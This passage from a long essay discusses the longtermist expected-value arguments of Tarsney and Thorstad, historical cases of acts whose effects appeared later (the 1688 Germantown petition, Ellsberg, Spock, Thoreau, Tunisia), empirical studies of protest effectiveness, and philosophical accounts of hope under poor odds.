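If humanity stays on Earth, Tarsney sets v at 6 billion healthy years of life per year, and the formula comes to roughly p × v ÷ r. Since p × v is 0.00012 healthy years per year, the gift's effect must last about 83 million years on average to be worth more than the 10,000 healthy years that public health would buy. If people spread to other stars, the number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time. The integral of t³e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴, so making the nullifying events ten times rarer can make the gift 10,000 times more valuable. Tarsney assumes that people expand at a tenth of the speed of light from about the year 3000, with 300 million people per star. On these figures, preventing extinction is worth more than public health if the nullifying events are more than about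 7,400 years apart.

| Average time between nullifying events | Value of the gift if humanity stays on Earth | Value if it settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

(1 = the value of spending the money on public health. The last step in the right-hand column is smaller because settlers would by then have run out of stars in the Milky Way.)

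The results depend heavily on the inputs. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and Earth supported a hundred times as much value as it does now, preventing extinction would be the better choice even without space travel, as long as the events were at least 170 years apart. Tarsney is fairly confident that they will be more than 100 years apart, but he sees no clear reason to rule out a gap longer than the universe has existed.

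Given this uncertainty, he averages over the possibilities instead of picking one. Suppose you think humanity has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever settling the stars and that, if it does, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the events are at least a million years apart. The chance of both is one in a million. But 47 million divided by a million is 47, so preventing extinction is still 47 times better than public health.

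This should make readers uneasy, as it does Tarsney, because the gift almost certainly changes nothing, and even if it works, most of its expected value comes from futures the donor thinks extremely unlikely. Someone who ignored chances this small would choose public health. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but for others it may depend on facts that nobody yet knows. He thinks longtermists should perhaps plan for thousands or millions of years, not billions. He also suspects that the effects of reforming institutions and values will fade sooner than the effects of ensuring humanity's survival, because reforms are easier to undo and easier for someone else to achieve later.

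### Thorstad's doubts and the replies

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad accepts that far-future benefits sometimes outweigh everything else, but thinks this is rare. His main evidence is that large shocks often have surprisingly little lasting effect. Economists found that fifty years after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, the areas that suffered most and least did not differ significantly in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Researchers have found some effects that may have lasted for centuries, such as lower social trust in the parts of Africa that the slave trade hit hardest, but others dispute many of these findings.

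Bombed cities are an imperfect guide to worldwide disasters, because a city can refill with people from elsewhere. Alexandrie and Eden (2025; see also the *Summary thread*) examined what three population models predict after a worldwide disaster. Only one model guaranteed a recovery from a disaster that killed people without destroying much else, and none did if the disaster destroyed people, natural resources and everything else in proportion. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity might therefore prevent a tenth or more of all future lives. This counts against Thorstad's expectation that effects fade, but also against giving priority to preventing extinction, since preventing smaller disasters might do as much lasting good for each life at stake.

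Thorstad's second doubt comes from cluelessness, since even a large effect may turn out to be good or bad. He adapts a formula from economics for how far to trust a noisy forecast. If someone starts with no view either way, she should multiply the forecast by

D = 1 ÷ (1 + variance of the forecast's error ÷ variance of her initial estimate).

If the first variance is 99 times the second, D is 0.01, and she should treat a forecast of 1,000 lives saved as a forecast of 10. He adds that hardly any forecasts over centuries have been checked for accuracy.

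Thorstad's exception is the Space Guard Survey, a search for dangerous asteroids that the US Congress funded in the 1990s. For $70 million, it has found about 95% of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre wide. It is an exception because extinction would last, astronomers have a good record of long-range prediction, and the only value judgement needed is whether it would be good for humanity to continue. Thorstad calculates a cost of $7 per future life saved, assuming a cautious 10¹³ future lives, but his own inputs give a higher figure. Such an impact happens about once in 6,000 centuries, and he supposes that an undetected one has a one in a million chance of killing everybody. A century's protection would then save 10¹³ ÷ 6,000 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 1,700 expected lives, at about $42,000 each, while good health charities save a life for several thousand dollars. If there are a hundred times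 as many future lives, the cost falls to $420 and the survey saves lives for less than those charities do, provided that a warning would let people survive.

He finds work on other risks less promising. If catastrophes are likely, preventing one achieves little because another will follow, and if they are unlikely, it is hard to find one to prevent. Efforts can also backfire. He notes that members of the effective altruism movement, who try to do as much good as possible with their money, put at least $30 million into OpenAI to make the AI industry more careful, and may have helped fund dangerous systems.

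In a reply that Thorstad discusses, Greaves and Tarsney argue that if preventing a catastrophe is astronomically valuable, even choosing a breakfast cereal becomes a longtermist decision, because one could buy a cheaper brand and donate the difference. Thorstad answers that this works only if reducing such risks is perhaps ten or twenty orders of magnitude better than anything else, which he doubts. But a donor needs only one option with lasting benefits, provided she knows about it and can give to it, so Thorstad's argument is more relevant to how most acts turn out than to what a donor should do.

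*Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), includes both supporters and critics of longtermism. Ord's chapter, *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, treats extinction and unrecoverable collapse as clear examples of effects that do not wash out, and compares preventing them with other ways of changing the future. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, denies that anyone can justifiably believe that they will have a non-negligible good influence on the world a billion years from now. That is compatible with Tarsney's suggestion of planning for thousands or millions of years. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, argues that critics who reject longtermism on moral grounds alone, whatever the facts about our influence, run into troubling results. If he is right, the debate depends mainly on which effects last.

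### Mattering after one's death

People who hope that their work will outlive them rarely have millions of years in mind. Tarsney's model also works for shorter periods, and it includes two ways a person's influence can end: the result is undone, or it would have happened by then anyway. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that parliament repeals the library law, and that without the campaign there would have been a 9% chance each year of parliament passing it. The two rates add up to 10%, so the campaign makes a difference for ten years on average. If nobody could ever repeal the law, the average would rise only to about eleven years. Campaigners who want a lasting effect would do better to look for something that other people are unlikely to do.

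One of them might instead record the memories of the oldest people in her village, which nobody else is going to do before they die. If there is a 1% chance each year that the recordings get lost, they will last 100 years on average. Suppose they give the village 5 hours of pleasure a year, or 500 hours in all. The law is worth 2 million hours a year for ten years, or 20 million in all. If her chance of tipping the vote is one in 100,000, her expected share is 200 hours, and she should make the recordings. If it is one in 10,000, her share is 2,000 hours, and she should join the campaign.

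## What does history show about effects that became visible only later?

A villager who records her neighbours' memories will probably never know who listens to them. Hannah Arendt, a German-born American political theorist, thought everyone who acts is in a similar position. In *The Human Condition* (1958) she used "action" to mean starting something new among other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hannah Arendt*, she thought that people in the middle of an action are too absorbed in their aims to see its full implications. Its meaning becomes clear only later, to whoever tells the story. Deeds, unlike objects such as tables, are lost unless people remember them. We would not know what made Socrates or Pericles remarkable if Plato and Thucydides had not written about them.

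Arendt's claim is about meaning, while Solnit's is mostly about effects. A storyteller can make an old act important to people now even if it caused nothing in the meantime, and an act can have large effects that nobody ever connects with it. Most of the stories people tell in support of Solnit's view mix meaning and effects.

### A petition in a drawer

On 18 April 1688, four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against the slave trade. They appealed to the Golden Rule and asked whether slaves did not have as much right to fight for their freedom as their owners had to keep them enslaved. Mueller's *Protest, 1688* follows the document through the Quaker hierarchy. The monthly meeting sent it to the quarterly meeting, which thought the matter too weighty to decide. The yearly meeting declined to judge it because the question concerned so many other places. The Quakers officially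 denounced slavery 88 years later, in 1776.

The Germantown petition against slavery is a weaker example than it first appears of Solnit's claim that history is full of people whose influence was greatest after they were gone. Hopkins, in *The Germantown Protest*, finds no evidence that anyone outside the Quaker meetings knew of the petition at the time. Any influence on the decision of 1776 must have passed through the few people who heard it, and other Quakers wrote against slavery in the following years without needing it. Christopher Friesen, who worked at the Mennonite meetinghouse that keeps the table on which the four men wrote the petition, says in Friends Journal's *Here Slavery's Death Began* that "as long as they lived, everybody kept their slaves."

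Nathan Kite published the petition in a Quaker magazine in 1844. Abolitionists used it to recruit supporters until the Civil War, and Hopkins says it helped to legitimise Quaker leadership of the antislavery movement. This effect, 156 years after the petition was written, was real but modest, because abolitionists had already founded a national society in 1833 and the petition gave their movement a historical precedent. The petition was later lost again. Some local Quakers remembered seeing it between 1965 and 1976, according to Philadelphia Yearly Meeting's *The Original 1688 Germantown Quaker Petition Against Slavery Is on View*, and one of them found it in a vault in 2005.

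The historian Katharine Gerbner (2006), in *Quaker Roots*, asks why the Germantown petition became an icon when few people outside universities read George Keith's *Exhortation*, the first antislavery protest printed in the colonies. Part of her answer is that the petition barely mentions the Bible and suits modern tastes. Even so, the curators of an exhibition in 2000 left out its references to Turks and to Europe. They had no reason to mention that Francis Daniel Pastorius, the best known of the four signatories, had agreed two years before signing it to be the proprietor of slaves for a land company. Later readers chose the petition and edited it, much as Arendt's account would lead us to expect.

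### The man in the back row

In August 1969 Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND Corporation analyst with access to top-secret papers, went to a conference of war resisters at Haverford College. One speaker, Randy Kehler, who had sent back his draft card, said he could look forward to joining his friends in prison because he knew that other people would carry on. In *A Change of Heart*, Ellsberg says hearing this felt as though an ax had split his head. He began to ask himself what he could do to end the Vietnam War if he was ready to go to prison for it.

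In autumn 1969, Daniel Ellsberg started copying the Pentagon Papers, a secret 7,000-page history of American decisions in Vietnam, and in 1971 he gave it to the New York Times. The government charged him with crimes carrying up to 115 years in prison, but a judge dismissed the case in 1973 after it emerged that people working for President Nixon had committed crimes against him.

There is strong evidence for the first link in this chain, Kehler's influence on Ellsberg. Ellsberg credited the speech more than once, and he acted within weeks of hearing it. But he went to Haverford "ready to be challenged and changed", having already lost faith in the war and begun to read about Gandhi's principles. Other speakers at the conference also moved him, including the Gandhian activist Janaki Tschannerl. In late September, he recalls in *Nuclear Hero's "Crime" Was Making Us Safer*, he told his friend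 Tony Russo about the study, and Russo replied that he ought to put it out. Without Kehler, Ellsberg might have done the same thing a little later, or not at all.

The link from the leak to the end of the war is much weaker. *Daniel Ellsberg discusses Pentagon Papers* (The Georgetown Voice, 2017) reports a speech in which Ellsberg said that the papers "didn't shorten the war by a day". He credits the White House's reaction to the leak. The White House feared that he had other documents, about Nixon's own plans, and set up a unit called the Plumbers, which burgled his psychoanalyst's office. Two of its leaders went on to plan the Watergate burglary, which led to Nixon's resignation. Ellsberg believes that Nixon would otherwise have stayed in office and continued the war. That is possible, since Watergate had already weakened Nixon when Congress banned further American bombing in Indochina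 in the summer of 1973. But American troops had left by then, and nobody can know what a stronger Nixon would have done over the next two years.

Long chains lose influence at each step. If one event affects a third only by way of a second, its influence on the third is the product of the two influences along the way. Suppose that the speech raised the probability of the leak by 0.5, that the leak raised the probability of Nixon's fall by 0.5, and that his fall raised the probability of the war ending by 1975 by 0.3. Then the speech raised the probability of the war ending by

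0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075.

These figures are invented, and 0.075 would be a very large influence for one speech. But it is an estimate made in hindsight. Kehler did not know that a man with secret documents in his safe was sitting in the back row, and most audiences do not include such a person. He could foresee that a speech about going to prison might strengthen someone's resolve, and that was a good enough reason to give it.

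### Dr Spock and the women in the rain

*Hope in the Dark* includes a story about a member of Women Strike for Peace, a group that campaigned against nuclear tests in the early 1960s. She felt foolish standing in the rain outside the White House. Years later she heard Benjamin Spock, the most famous children's doctor in America and by then a leading peace activist, say that his turning point had been seeing a small group of women protesting there in the rain.

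Solnit says only that she read the anecdote somewhere. The activist Paul Loeb had already told a fuller version in *Soul of a Citizen* (1999), where he identifies the woman as his friend Lisa Peattie. So the story depends on Peattie's memory of a speech in which Spock described his own memory.

A protest in the rain did take place on 15 January 1962, when, according to Boulton, nearly 2,000 women and children picketed the White House and posted soggy letters to President Kennedy. That was not a small group, though Spock may have seen only a few of them, or a different protest. The bigger problem is that he gave other reasons for changing his mind. In 1968 he told Life magazine that his turning point was Kennedy's argument for resuming tests, which convinced him that a country would find an excuse for more bombs whether it was ahead or behind. The New England Historical Society's *The Trial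 of Dr. Benjamin Spock* quotes the passage. In 1972, in the Medical World News profile *Spotlight on candidate Spock*, he said he had been "reluctantly persuaded" that without a test ban more children would die of cancer or leukaemia. He did not mention the women in either account.

These explanations are compatible. Seeing the women could have made him listen to Kennedy more critically that spring. But people often describe several turning points and may choose the one that suits the audience, and a man speaking at a peace rally has a good reason to mention the women in the rain.

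Spock's later actions are better documented. The King Institute's *Spock, Benjamin* records that in November 1965 he urged Coretta Scott King to press her husband to join the peace movement. In January 1967 Ramparts magazine published photographs of Vietnamese children injured in the war, with an introduction by Spock. The photographs deeply affected Martin Luther King, who gave his most famous speech against the war three months later.

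The women also had a more direct effect. Kennedy said at a press conference on the day of the picket that he had seen them and considered their message received. Nineteen months later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which the group had asked for. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave much of the credit to Women Strike for Peace and other campaigners. The Cuban missile crisis, which came between the picket and the treaty, probably mattered more. Still, the evidence for the women's effect on the treaty is better than the evidence for the Spock story, which is more popular because it is surprising.

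### From Concord to Montgomery

In July 1846 Henry David Thoreau spent a night in jail in Concord, Massachusetts, for refusing to pay a tax to a government that protected slavery and was fighting Mexico. He explained his refusal in an 1849 essay now known as "Civil Disobedience". Few people read it before he died in 1862. The usual story is that it then inspired Gandhi, who inspired Martin Luther King Jr.

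Gandhi admired Thoreau's essay and printed extracts from it in his South African newspaper in 1907. But in a letter of 1935 he denied that he had taken the idea of civil disobedience from Thoreau, saying that the resistance in South Africa was well advanced before he read the essay. It gave him an English name for what he was doing and a respectable American writer to quote. Solnit leaves Thoreau out and traces King's tactics to Gandhi, and Gandhi's to Tolstoy and the British suffragists. Tolstoy's influence is well supported, since Gandhi wrote in his autobiography that *The Kingdom of God Is Within You* had overwhelmed him.

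The bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, began in December 1955 because black residents had had enough and local organisers were ready to act when the police arrested Rosa Parks. King had read Thoreau as a student and had heard about Gandhi long before then. Bayard Rustin, an activist who had studied Gandhi's methods in India, arrived in February 1956 and helped King turn the boycott into a disciplined nonviolent campaign. In both countries, older ideas shaped a struggle that had already begun.

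This is Solnit's strongest case, because the people at the end of the chain said what they had read and visibly used it. Thoreau's essay could reach so many people because, unlike the Germantown petition, it was in print. One reader was Ellsberg, who went to Haverford hoping to find out what Thoreau meant by casting "your whole vote". But several people may independently arrive at an idea that many find useful. The more natural civil disobedience is as a response to injustice, the less its history depended on any one author.

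### Tunisia after 2015

Solnit's 2015 foreword gives a more recent example. On 17 December 2010 Mohamed Bouazizi, a poor Tunisian street vendor whom the police had harassed, set himself on fire. Protests spread, and the dictator Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled four weeks later. Uprisings followed in other Arab countries. Solnit wrote that Tunisia's revolution had led to peaceful elections in 2014, but that it was too soon to say what it all meant.

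That caution proved wise in July 2021, when President Kais Saied, whom Tunisians had elected in 2019, dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament. He later dissolved parliament and, after a referendum with about 30% turnout, brought in a constitution that gave him much more power. Turnout in the parliamentary elections that followed was about 11%. Saied won a second term in October 2024 with about 90% of the vote, after the authorities had jailed or disqualified most of his serious rivals. In November 2025 an appeals court sentenced opposition politicians, lawyers and businessmen to as much as 45 years in prison for conspiring against the state.

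Someone assessing the results of Tunisia's revolution in 2015 would have found a democracy, but ten years later they would have found an autocracy. The revolution still had value, because Tunisians had about a decade of competitive elections and much freer speech, which were good in themselves. In the terms used to measure lasting effects, the change had high significance but low persistence. It may also have left habits and memories that will matter later.

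The same desperate act can also have enormous political consequences or none. Bouazizi's death clearly set off the protests, but Solnit herself says that activist networks had already prepared the way for them. Abdesslem Trimech, another vendor, had set himself on fire in the Tunisian city of Monastir nine months earlier. No revolution followed, and most people outside Tunisia have not heard of him. Doctors in Tunis reported a steep rise in self-immolations after 2011, and none of these brought down a government.

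### Too soon to tell

Solnit's favourite comment about political change comes from Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, who was asked about the French Revolution in the early 1970s and replied that it was too soon to tell. In 2011 Charles Freeman, an American diplomat who interpreted during Nixon's 1972 visit, said that Zhou was talking about the French upheavals of 1968, not the revolution of 1789. Solnit acknowledges the doubt but says that declining to judge after even four years shows unusual patience.

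That is fair, but the two readings support different advice. Waiting four years to judge the events of 1968 is ordinary prudence, while waiting 180 years to judge a revolution leaves it unclear what could ever count as evidence. If it is always too soon to say that a campaign failed, it is also always too soon to say that one succeeded, and Solnit's argument depends on some successes. Tunisia's case suggests that it is better to give the date along with the verdict.

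### Counting campaigns

Individual stories cannot show how often protest works. The best-known attempt to measure this is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. The book covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Chenoweth and Stephan counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its aim within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the result. By this measure, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. They attribute the difference mainly to the larger size of nonviolent campaigns, because many more people are able and willing to join a campaign that doesn't use weapons.

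These figures are far better than the pessimists Solnit describes would predict. But the data include only campaigns that researchers could find and that had at least a thousand participants, so many movements that died out early are missing. People may also choose nonviolence more often when the government is already weak, and that weakness would then explain some of the difference.

In "The Future of Nonviolent Resistance" (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, down from about 65% in the 1990s. Violent campaigns since 2010 did much worse, at about 8%. Chenoweth suggests several reasons for the decline in nonviolent success: average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3%, movements came to rely on street demonstrations instead of strikes and other ways of withholding cooperation, and governments learned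 how to respond. Someone who used the 1990s success rate as a forecast would have been too hopeful.

The definition of success also leaves out the later effects that Solnit cares about. A campaign that fails but inspires a victory thirty years later counts as a failure, and one that wins but later loses its gains, as in Tunisia, counts as a success.

### Rain as an experiment

It is hard to tell what a protest caused, because large protests happen where people already agree with them. "Do Political Protests Matter?" (2013), by Andreas Madestam and three fellow economists, uses rain to get around this problem. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held its first big rallies across the United States, and fewer people came where it rained. After allowing for how often it usually rains in a place in April, whether it rained that day was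 nearly random. The researchers could therefore compare rainy and dry districts almost as if they had assigned the crowds at random.

Where it stayed dry during the Tea Party's Tax Day rallies in April 2009, the local movement was stronger afterwards than where it rained, more people shared its views, and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 midterm elections. Members of Congress from those districts also voted more conservatively. The researchers estimated that each additional protester produced well over one additional Republican vote.

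This gives the undecided marcher an estimate of what one more person adds, which thresholds and thought experiments could not. If one more person at a rally adds, say, five votes, her chance of deciding an election is about five times that of someone who only votes. Rain may also have made the rallies shorter and duller, so some of the effect may come from better rallies in good weather rather than from extra people. The effect was visible eighteen months later, and Solnit would not have welcomed it.

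In "Agenda Seeding" (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Protests in which protesters used violence had the opposite effect. Using rainfall in April 1968, after King's murder, Wasow estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans. Nixon won that November by less than one point, and Wasow concludes that the violence probably tipped the election. Such backlash makes it hard to know in advance whether a protest will help or harm its cause, although here the tactics were some indication.

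Both studies cover a few years at most. Soumyajit Mazumder looked for effects over half a century in "The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes" (2018). He found that white people in counties that had civil rights protests in the early 1960s were more likely to be Democrats and to support affirmative action, and expressed less racial resentment, than white people in otherwise similar counties. If the protests caused this difference, it is an example of what Solnit describes, an effect that nobody could have seen at the time.

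But no chance factor such as rainfall separated the effect of the protests from the effect of where they took place. Activists may have protested where white opinion was already easier to move, such as in university towns, and those towns may have grown more liberal anyway. Michael Biggs, Christopher Barrie and Kenneth Andrews re-examined the question in 2020 and concluded that the evidence does not show that local protests made white people's attitudes more liberal. More generally, researchers can isolate the effect of a protest well over months, but too many other things change over decades, the timescale on which Solnit's claim is most distinctive.

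### Fourteen movements

"Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States" (2024), by Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons, offers sobering evidence from fourteen movements between 2017 and 2022, including campaigns on guns, immigration, the climate, women's rights and racism. Gethin and Pons compared surveys, internet searches and Twitter posts before and after each movement began, and compared places with large protests to places with small ones. The protests prompted a lot of online activity but, with one exception, did not measurably change people's political views or how they voted.

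The exception was the Black Lives Matter protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, which changed views about racial discrimination and won votes for the Democrats. The estimated effects of the other protests were close to zero, and there was enough data to make those estimates precise.

A success rate of one in fourteen is low, and it fits Chenoweth's finding that recent movements have achieved less. But protests can do more than change public opinion. They may train organisers, frighten a legislator, or introduce marchers to people with whom they later do something more effective. Opinion could also change later, once the marchers become teachers and judges, which Gethin and Pons could not have detected. But activists who rely on such effects should admit that they don't have evidence for them.

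### Which efforts people remember

Solnit thinks people tend to forget the victories that would give them reason to hope. Victories go uncelebrated, she writes, because they are partial and people soon get used to them. Her example is East Timor, whose independence foreign activists worked for over decades and then stopped discussing. Her critics can argue that memory instead makes hope look more justified than it is, because people rarely tell stories about petitions that had no effect.

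Both can be true, because people forget that a change was once a victory and also forget efforts that led nowhere. The second kind of forgetting matters more to someone deciding whether to act. Suppose that ten protests in every thousand have a large delayed effect, and that historians remember 80% of those but only 1% of the rest.

| | Large later effect | No large later effect | Share with a large effect |
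|---|---|---|---|
| All protests | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Protests that people remember | 8 | 10 | 44% |

In this example, a reader of history books would think that almost half of all protests eventually change the world, but only ten in a thousand do. Even that figure overstates the protesters' influence, because some of those ten changes would have happened without them.

Looking only for good results is also misleading. On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo, and within six weeks most of Europe was at war. Princip wanted to free the South Slavs from Austrian rule. He died in prison in April 1918, and a South Slav state was formed that December. He fits Solnit's description of a person whose influence was greatest after his death, but the war had killed millions.

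Graffiti in the Syrian city of Deraa is a closer comparison with a petition than an assassination is. In early 2011, teenagers there who were inspired by the uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt painted slogans against the government on a wall. The police arrested and tortured them. Their families protested, soldiers fired on the crowds, and the war that followed killed hundreds of thousands of people. The boys did nothing wrong, and the blame belongs to the regime, which fell in December 2024. But if Bouazizi's act counts as evidence of what one person can set off, theirs does too. Arendt thought that people could live with the unpredictability of action only because they can make promises, and with its irreversibility only because they can forgive.

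### How far the evidence supports Solnit

Acts sometimes have important effects long afterwards, which the people involved could not have predicted. Kehler's speech is enough to establish this. Solnit is also right that people in the 1960s could not have imagined much of the present. These facts are strong evidence against the certainty that nothing can change.

She goes further in her interview with Sasseen, crediting everything good to people who took an active part, as thinkers or as campaigners. That claim is too strong unless "taking part" covers nearly everything people do. In her foreword, she says Iowa came to get 28% of its electricity from wind because wind was sensible and affordable, not because anyone had overthrown anything.

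There is little evidence that an act with no visible result probably had a hidden one. Where researchers can measure carefully, they find that most recent American movements had little effect on public opinion, and the effects they do find usually appeared within two years. Some effects do take decades to appear, but few are on record, and researchers can rarely be certain of them. A campaigner who has seen no results after several years should therefore lower her estimate of her influence, though not to zero.

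People who act without knowing the outcome can make later effects more likely. Thoreau and Ellsberg left texts that strangers could use, while the four men in Germantown left their petition on a single sheet, which Quakers mislaid twice. Speakers can't choose who will hear them, but they can speak in public, and a committee can print its petition before filing it.

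## Is it rational to hope when the odds are poor?

The standard account of hope allows a campaigner to keep hoping for success after she has lowered her estimate of the odds to a few per cent, since she wants the result and thinks it possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes two versions of this account from the 1960s. R. S. Downie required that the outcome be physically possible, however improbable. J. P. Day required only that the person wish for it and give it "some degree of probability, however small".

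Most philosophers who write about hope now think this account leaves something out. Suppose Nora and Tom run a campaign to reopen their village's railway station. A station would save each of them 5,000 hours of driving over the rest of their working lives, and the campaign will take each of them 60 hours. They agree that it has a 2% chance if they both work hard at it and no chance if either drops out. They want the station equally, but Nora hopes for it, while Tom, who comes to meetings because he promised to, despairs of it. If two people can share a desire and a credence when only one of them hopes, hope must involve something more. Ariel Meirav raised this objection in 2009 using the two prisoners in the film *The Shawshank Redemption*, who long equally for freedom and agree on the odds of escape, though only one of them hopes.

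The standard account also fails to explain why hope keeps people going. Milona (2020), in *Philosophy of Hope*, describes an example from Adrienne Martin in which two cancer patients join a drug trial that gives them less than a 1% chance of a cure. Alan and Bess want the cure equally and accept the odds. Alan hopes a little, but he says he enrolled mainly to help future patients. Bess says the bare possibility of a cure keeps her going. The standard account describes both patients correctly but doesn't explain the difference between them.

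### What Tom would have to change

Tom's estimate of the odds is reasonable, and he can't make himself want the station more. For him to hope as Nora does, something else about him has to change, and philosophers disagree about what.

Luc Bovens thinks that hoping involves mental imaging, which means spending time and mental energy on what the hoped-for outcome would be like, as when Nora pictures the 7:52 pulling in. He adds that such imagining is pleasant, that it teaches people what they care about, and that when the hope is for somebody else it is part of loving them. But Tom may picture the 7:52 just as vividly and feel worse for it. *Imaginative Hope* (2024) makes a narrower claim, which Tom's daydreams don't count against. It argues that one kind of hope, in which people imagine themselves living in the future they want, matters most for goals that need many people to act together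 over a long time, as political goals usually do.

*Hope and Its Place in Mind* (Pettit, 2004) treats substantial hope as a policy of acting as if a good outcome has a decent chance, even when the odds are poor. Pettit compares it to the advice that someone quoted $100,000 by a builder should plan as if the work will cost $110,000, even if they believe the quote. Just as the higher figure guards the client against an overspend, hope guards a person against losing heart. It also keeps her steady when the evidence fluctuates, so that she doesn't give up every time she gets a rude letter, for example. Pettit denies that this is self-deception, because she can openly admit that the odds are poor and that she has decided not to dwell on them.

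But Nora should not sell her car. Similarly, as Milona points out, Bess can hope intensely for a cure and still write her will. Acting as if success were likely would also make Nora overestimate how much effort the campaign is worth. At a 2% chance, it is worth up to 0.02 × 5,000 = 100 hours of her time, but if she pretended the chance was 50%, it would seem worth 2,500. Pettit's policy is sensible only if it applies to her spirits and not to how much time and money she commits, which makes it much weaker than acting as if the campaign will probably win.

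Martin thinks that hopeful people take the chances as they are and treat them as good enough. On her view, Tom could keep his 2% estimate and still hope, provided he saw those odds as permitting him to plan, daydream and look forward to the station, and saw his wish for it as a reason to do so. This fits Nora and Bess very well. The usual objection is that it makes hope too intellectual, because people sometimes hope against their own judgement. Bovens describes a spectator at a motor race who is ashamed to find himself hoping for a crash. He doesn't think his wish gives him a reason for anything. Martin's view probably works better for hopes that people are willing to defend, as campaigners usually are.

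Cheshire Calhoun locates the difference in a person's unreflective sense of what is coming. Tom's sense of the future already includes failure, so an evening of leafleting feels wasted to him even though he agrees that the campaign is worth the time. Nora's sense of the future includes trains. Rioux (2021), in *Hope: Conceptual and Normative Issues*, finds it unclear whether Calhoun and Bovens have identified something separate from desire, since wanting a thing badly may simply include imagining it and attending to it. Another difficulty is that Nora expects to lose, and if she also has a settled sense that she will win, she will probably give up one of the two.

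Chignell (2022), in *The Focus Theory of Hope*, explains the difference by what each person focuses on. Nora tends to think "it's only 2%, but it's *possible*", and Tom tends to think "it's possible, but it's *only 2%*". In Chignell's terms, the improbability has "swamped" the possibility for Tom, so it is what strikes him most when he thinks about the station. Nora can have bad days and still hope, because what counts is how she is generally disposed to think. Chignell also thinks people have some control over how they attend to a thing even when they cannot control whether they want it. Tom could therefore correct himself each time he starts to dwell on the odds, and in time his disposition might change.

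A defender of the standard account can answer that the desire itself might include this way of attending. Milona's *Finding Hope* similarly keeps belief and desire as the only ingredients, but requires the belief that the outcome is possible to shape the desire directly. A diner who wants pie begins to hope for it when she hears that the kitchen may run out, and starts trying to catch the waiter's eye. On this view, Tom's desire is shaped by his belief that the station won't reopen instead of his belief that it might. Rioux replies that people can despair of something without having concluded that it won't happen. Chignell's version avoids this problem and also gives Tom something to do.

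### Must the odds reach some minimum?

Philosophers mostly agree that a hope can be irrational because it doesn't fit the evidence or because it is bad for the person's aims. The evidence has to leave the outcome possible, and many philosophers add that a person cannot reasonably hope for something she knows will not happen. Nora's hope easily meets both of these conditions.

A few philosophers set a stricter standard. In *Hope and Reasons*, Moellendorf (2020) considers the hope that Angela Merkel will become president of the United States. Merkel was not born an American citizen, so this would take a constitutional amendment. That is possible, but Moellendorf thinks it is too unlikely for anyone to hope for. He argues that every hope needs a minimum probability, much lower than the one belief needs, and that the minimum rises with how much a person would lose by hoping. Michael Milona and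 Katie Stockdale hold that a hope can be out of proportion to the odds, as a fear can be out of proportion to the danger. By their standard, Bess hopes for the right thing but too strongly.

Nora's case shows how the minimum chance could vary with what a person gives up by acting. If campaigning takes her 60 hours, it is worthwhile when the chance is above 60 ÷ 5,000 = 1.2%. If the county offers the village an express bus in return for ending the campaign, and the bus is worth 400 hours to her, she should hold out for the station only if its chance is above (400 + 60) ÷ 5,000 = 9.2%, so at 2% she should take the bus.

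These minimum odds apply to campaigning, however. Nora could take the bus and still hope that somebody will reopen the line one day, and she would spend only a little time daydreaming. Moellendorf's minimum seems to come from what people give up to hope, and where they give up nothing, it is hard to see what is wrong with hoping for something very improbable. Martin likewise thinks that people who criticise long-shot hopes are usually objecting to impractical behaviour. The hope that Merkel will be president may seem silly only because nobody could do anything useful with it.

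Moellendorf also concludes that critics of a hope should have to show that its odds are too poor. Hopes have drawbacks, which suggests that the hopeful person should first show that the odds are good enough, but hopes also relieve anxiety and help people work together. He does not say that anyone must hope. Other motives, such as solidarity or a sense of justice, can also lead people to act, and a person who acts on a hope that others have abandoned may suffer greatly for it.

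Immanuel Kant defended a similar permission in the eighteenth century. He considered "For what may I hope?" one of the basic questions of philosophy, and one of his answers was that people may hope for humanity's moral progress, because they have a duty to work for it and a poor historical record does not prove it impossible. Without this hope, he wrote, the desire to benefit the common good would "never have warmed the human heart". His permission covers goals that people have a duty to pursue, so it would help an opponent of slavery more than it would help Nora. He also relied on a kind of faith that nature is ordered towards progress. Someone without that faith knows only that progress has not been proved impossible, which allows her to hope for it but gives her no reason to expect it.

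### Whether hoping serves one's ends

Hope is practically rational if it helps a person get what she wants, taking all her goals into account. Moellendorf gives two cases where hope fails this test. A dying patient fantasises about recovery when she could be settling her affairs or enjoying her garden. A political activist turns down modest reforms that he could get, because they would distract from a much better one that he almost certainly can't get.

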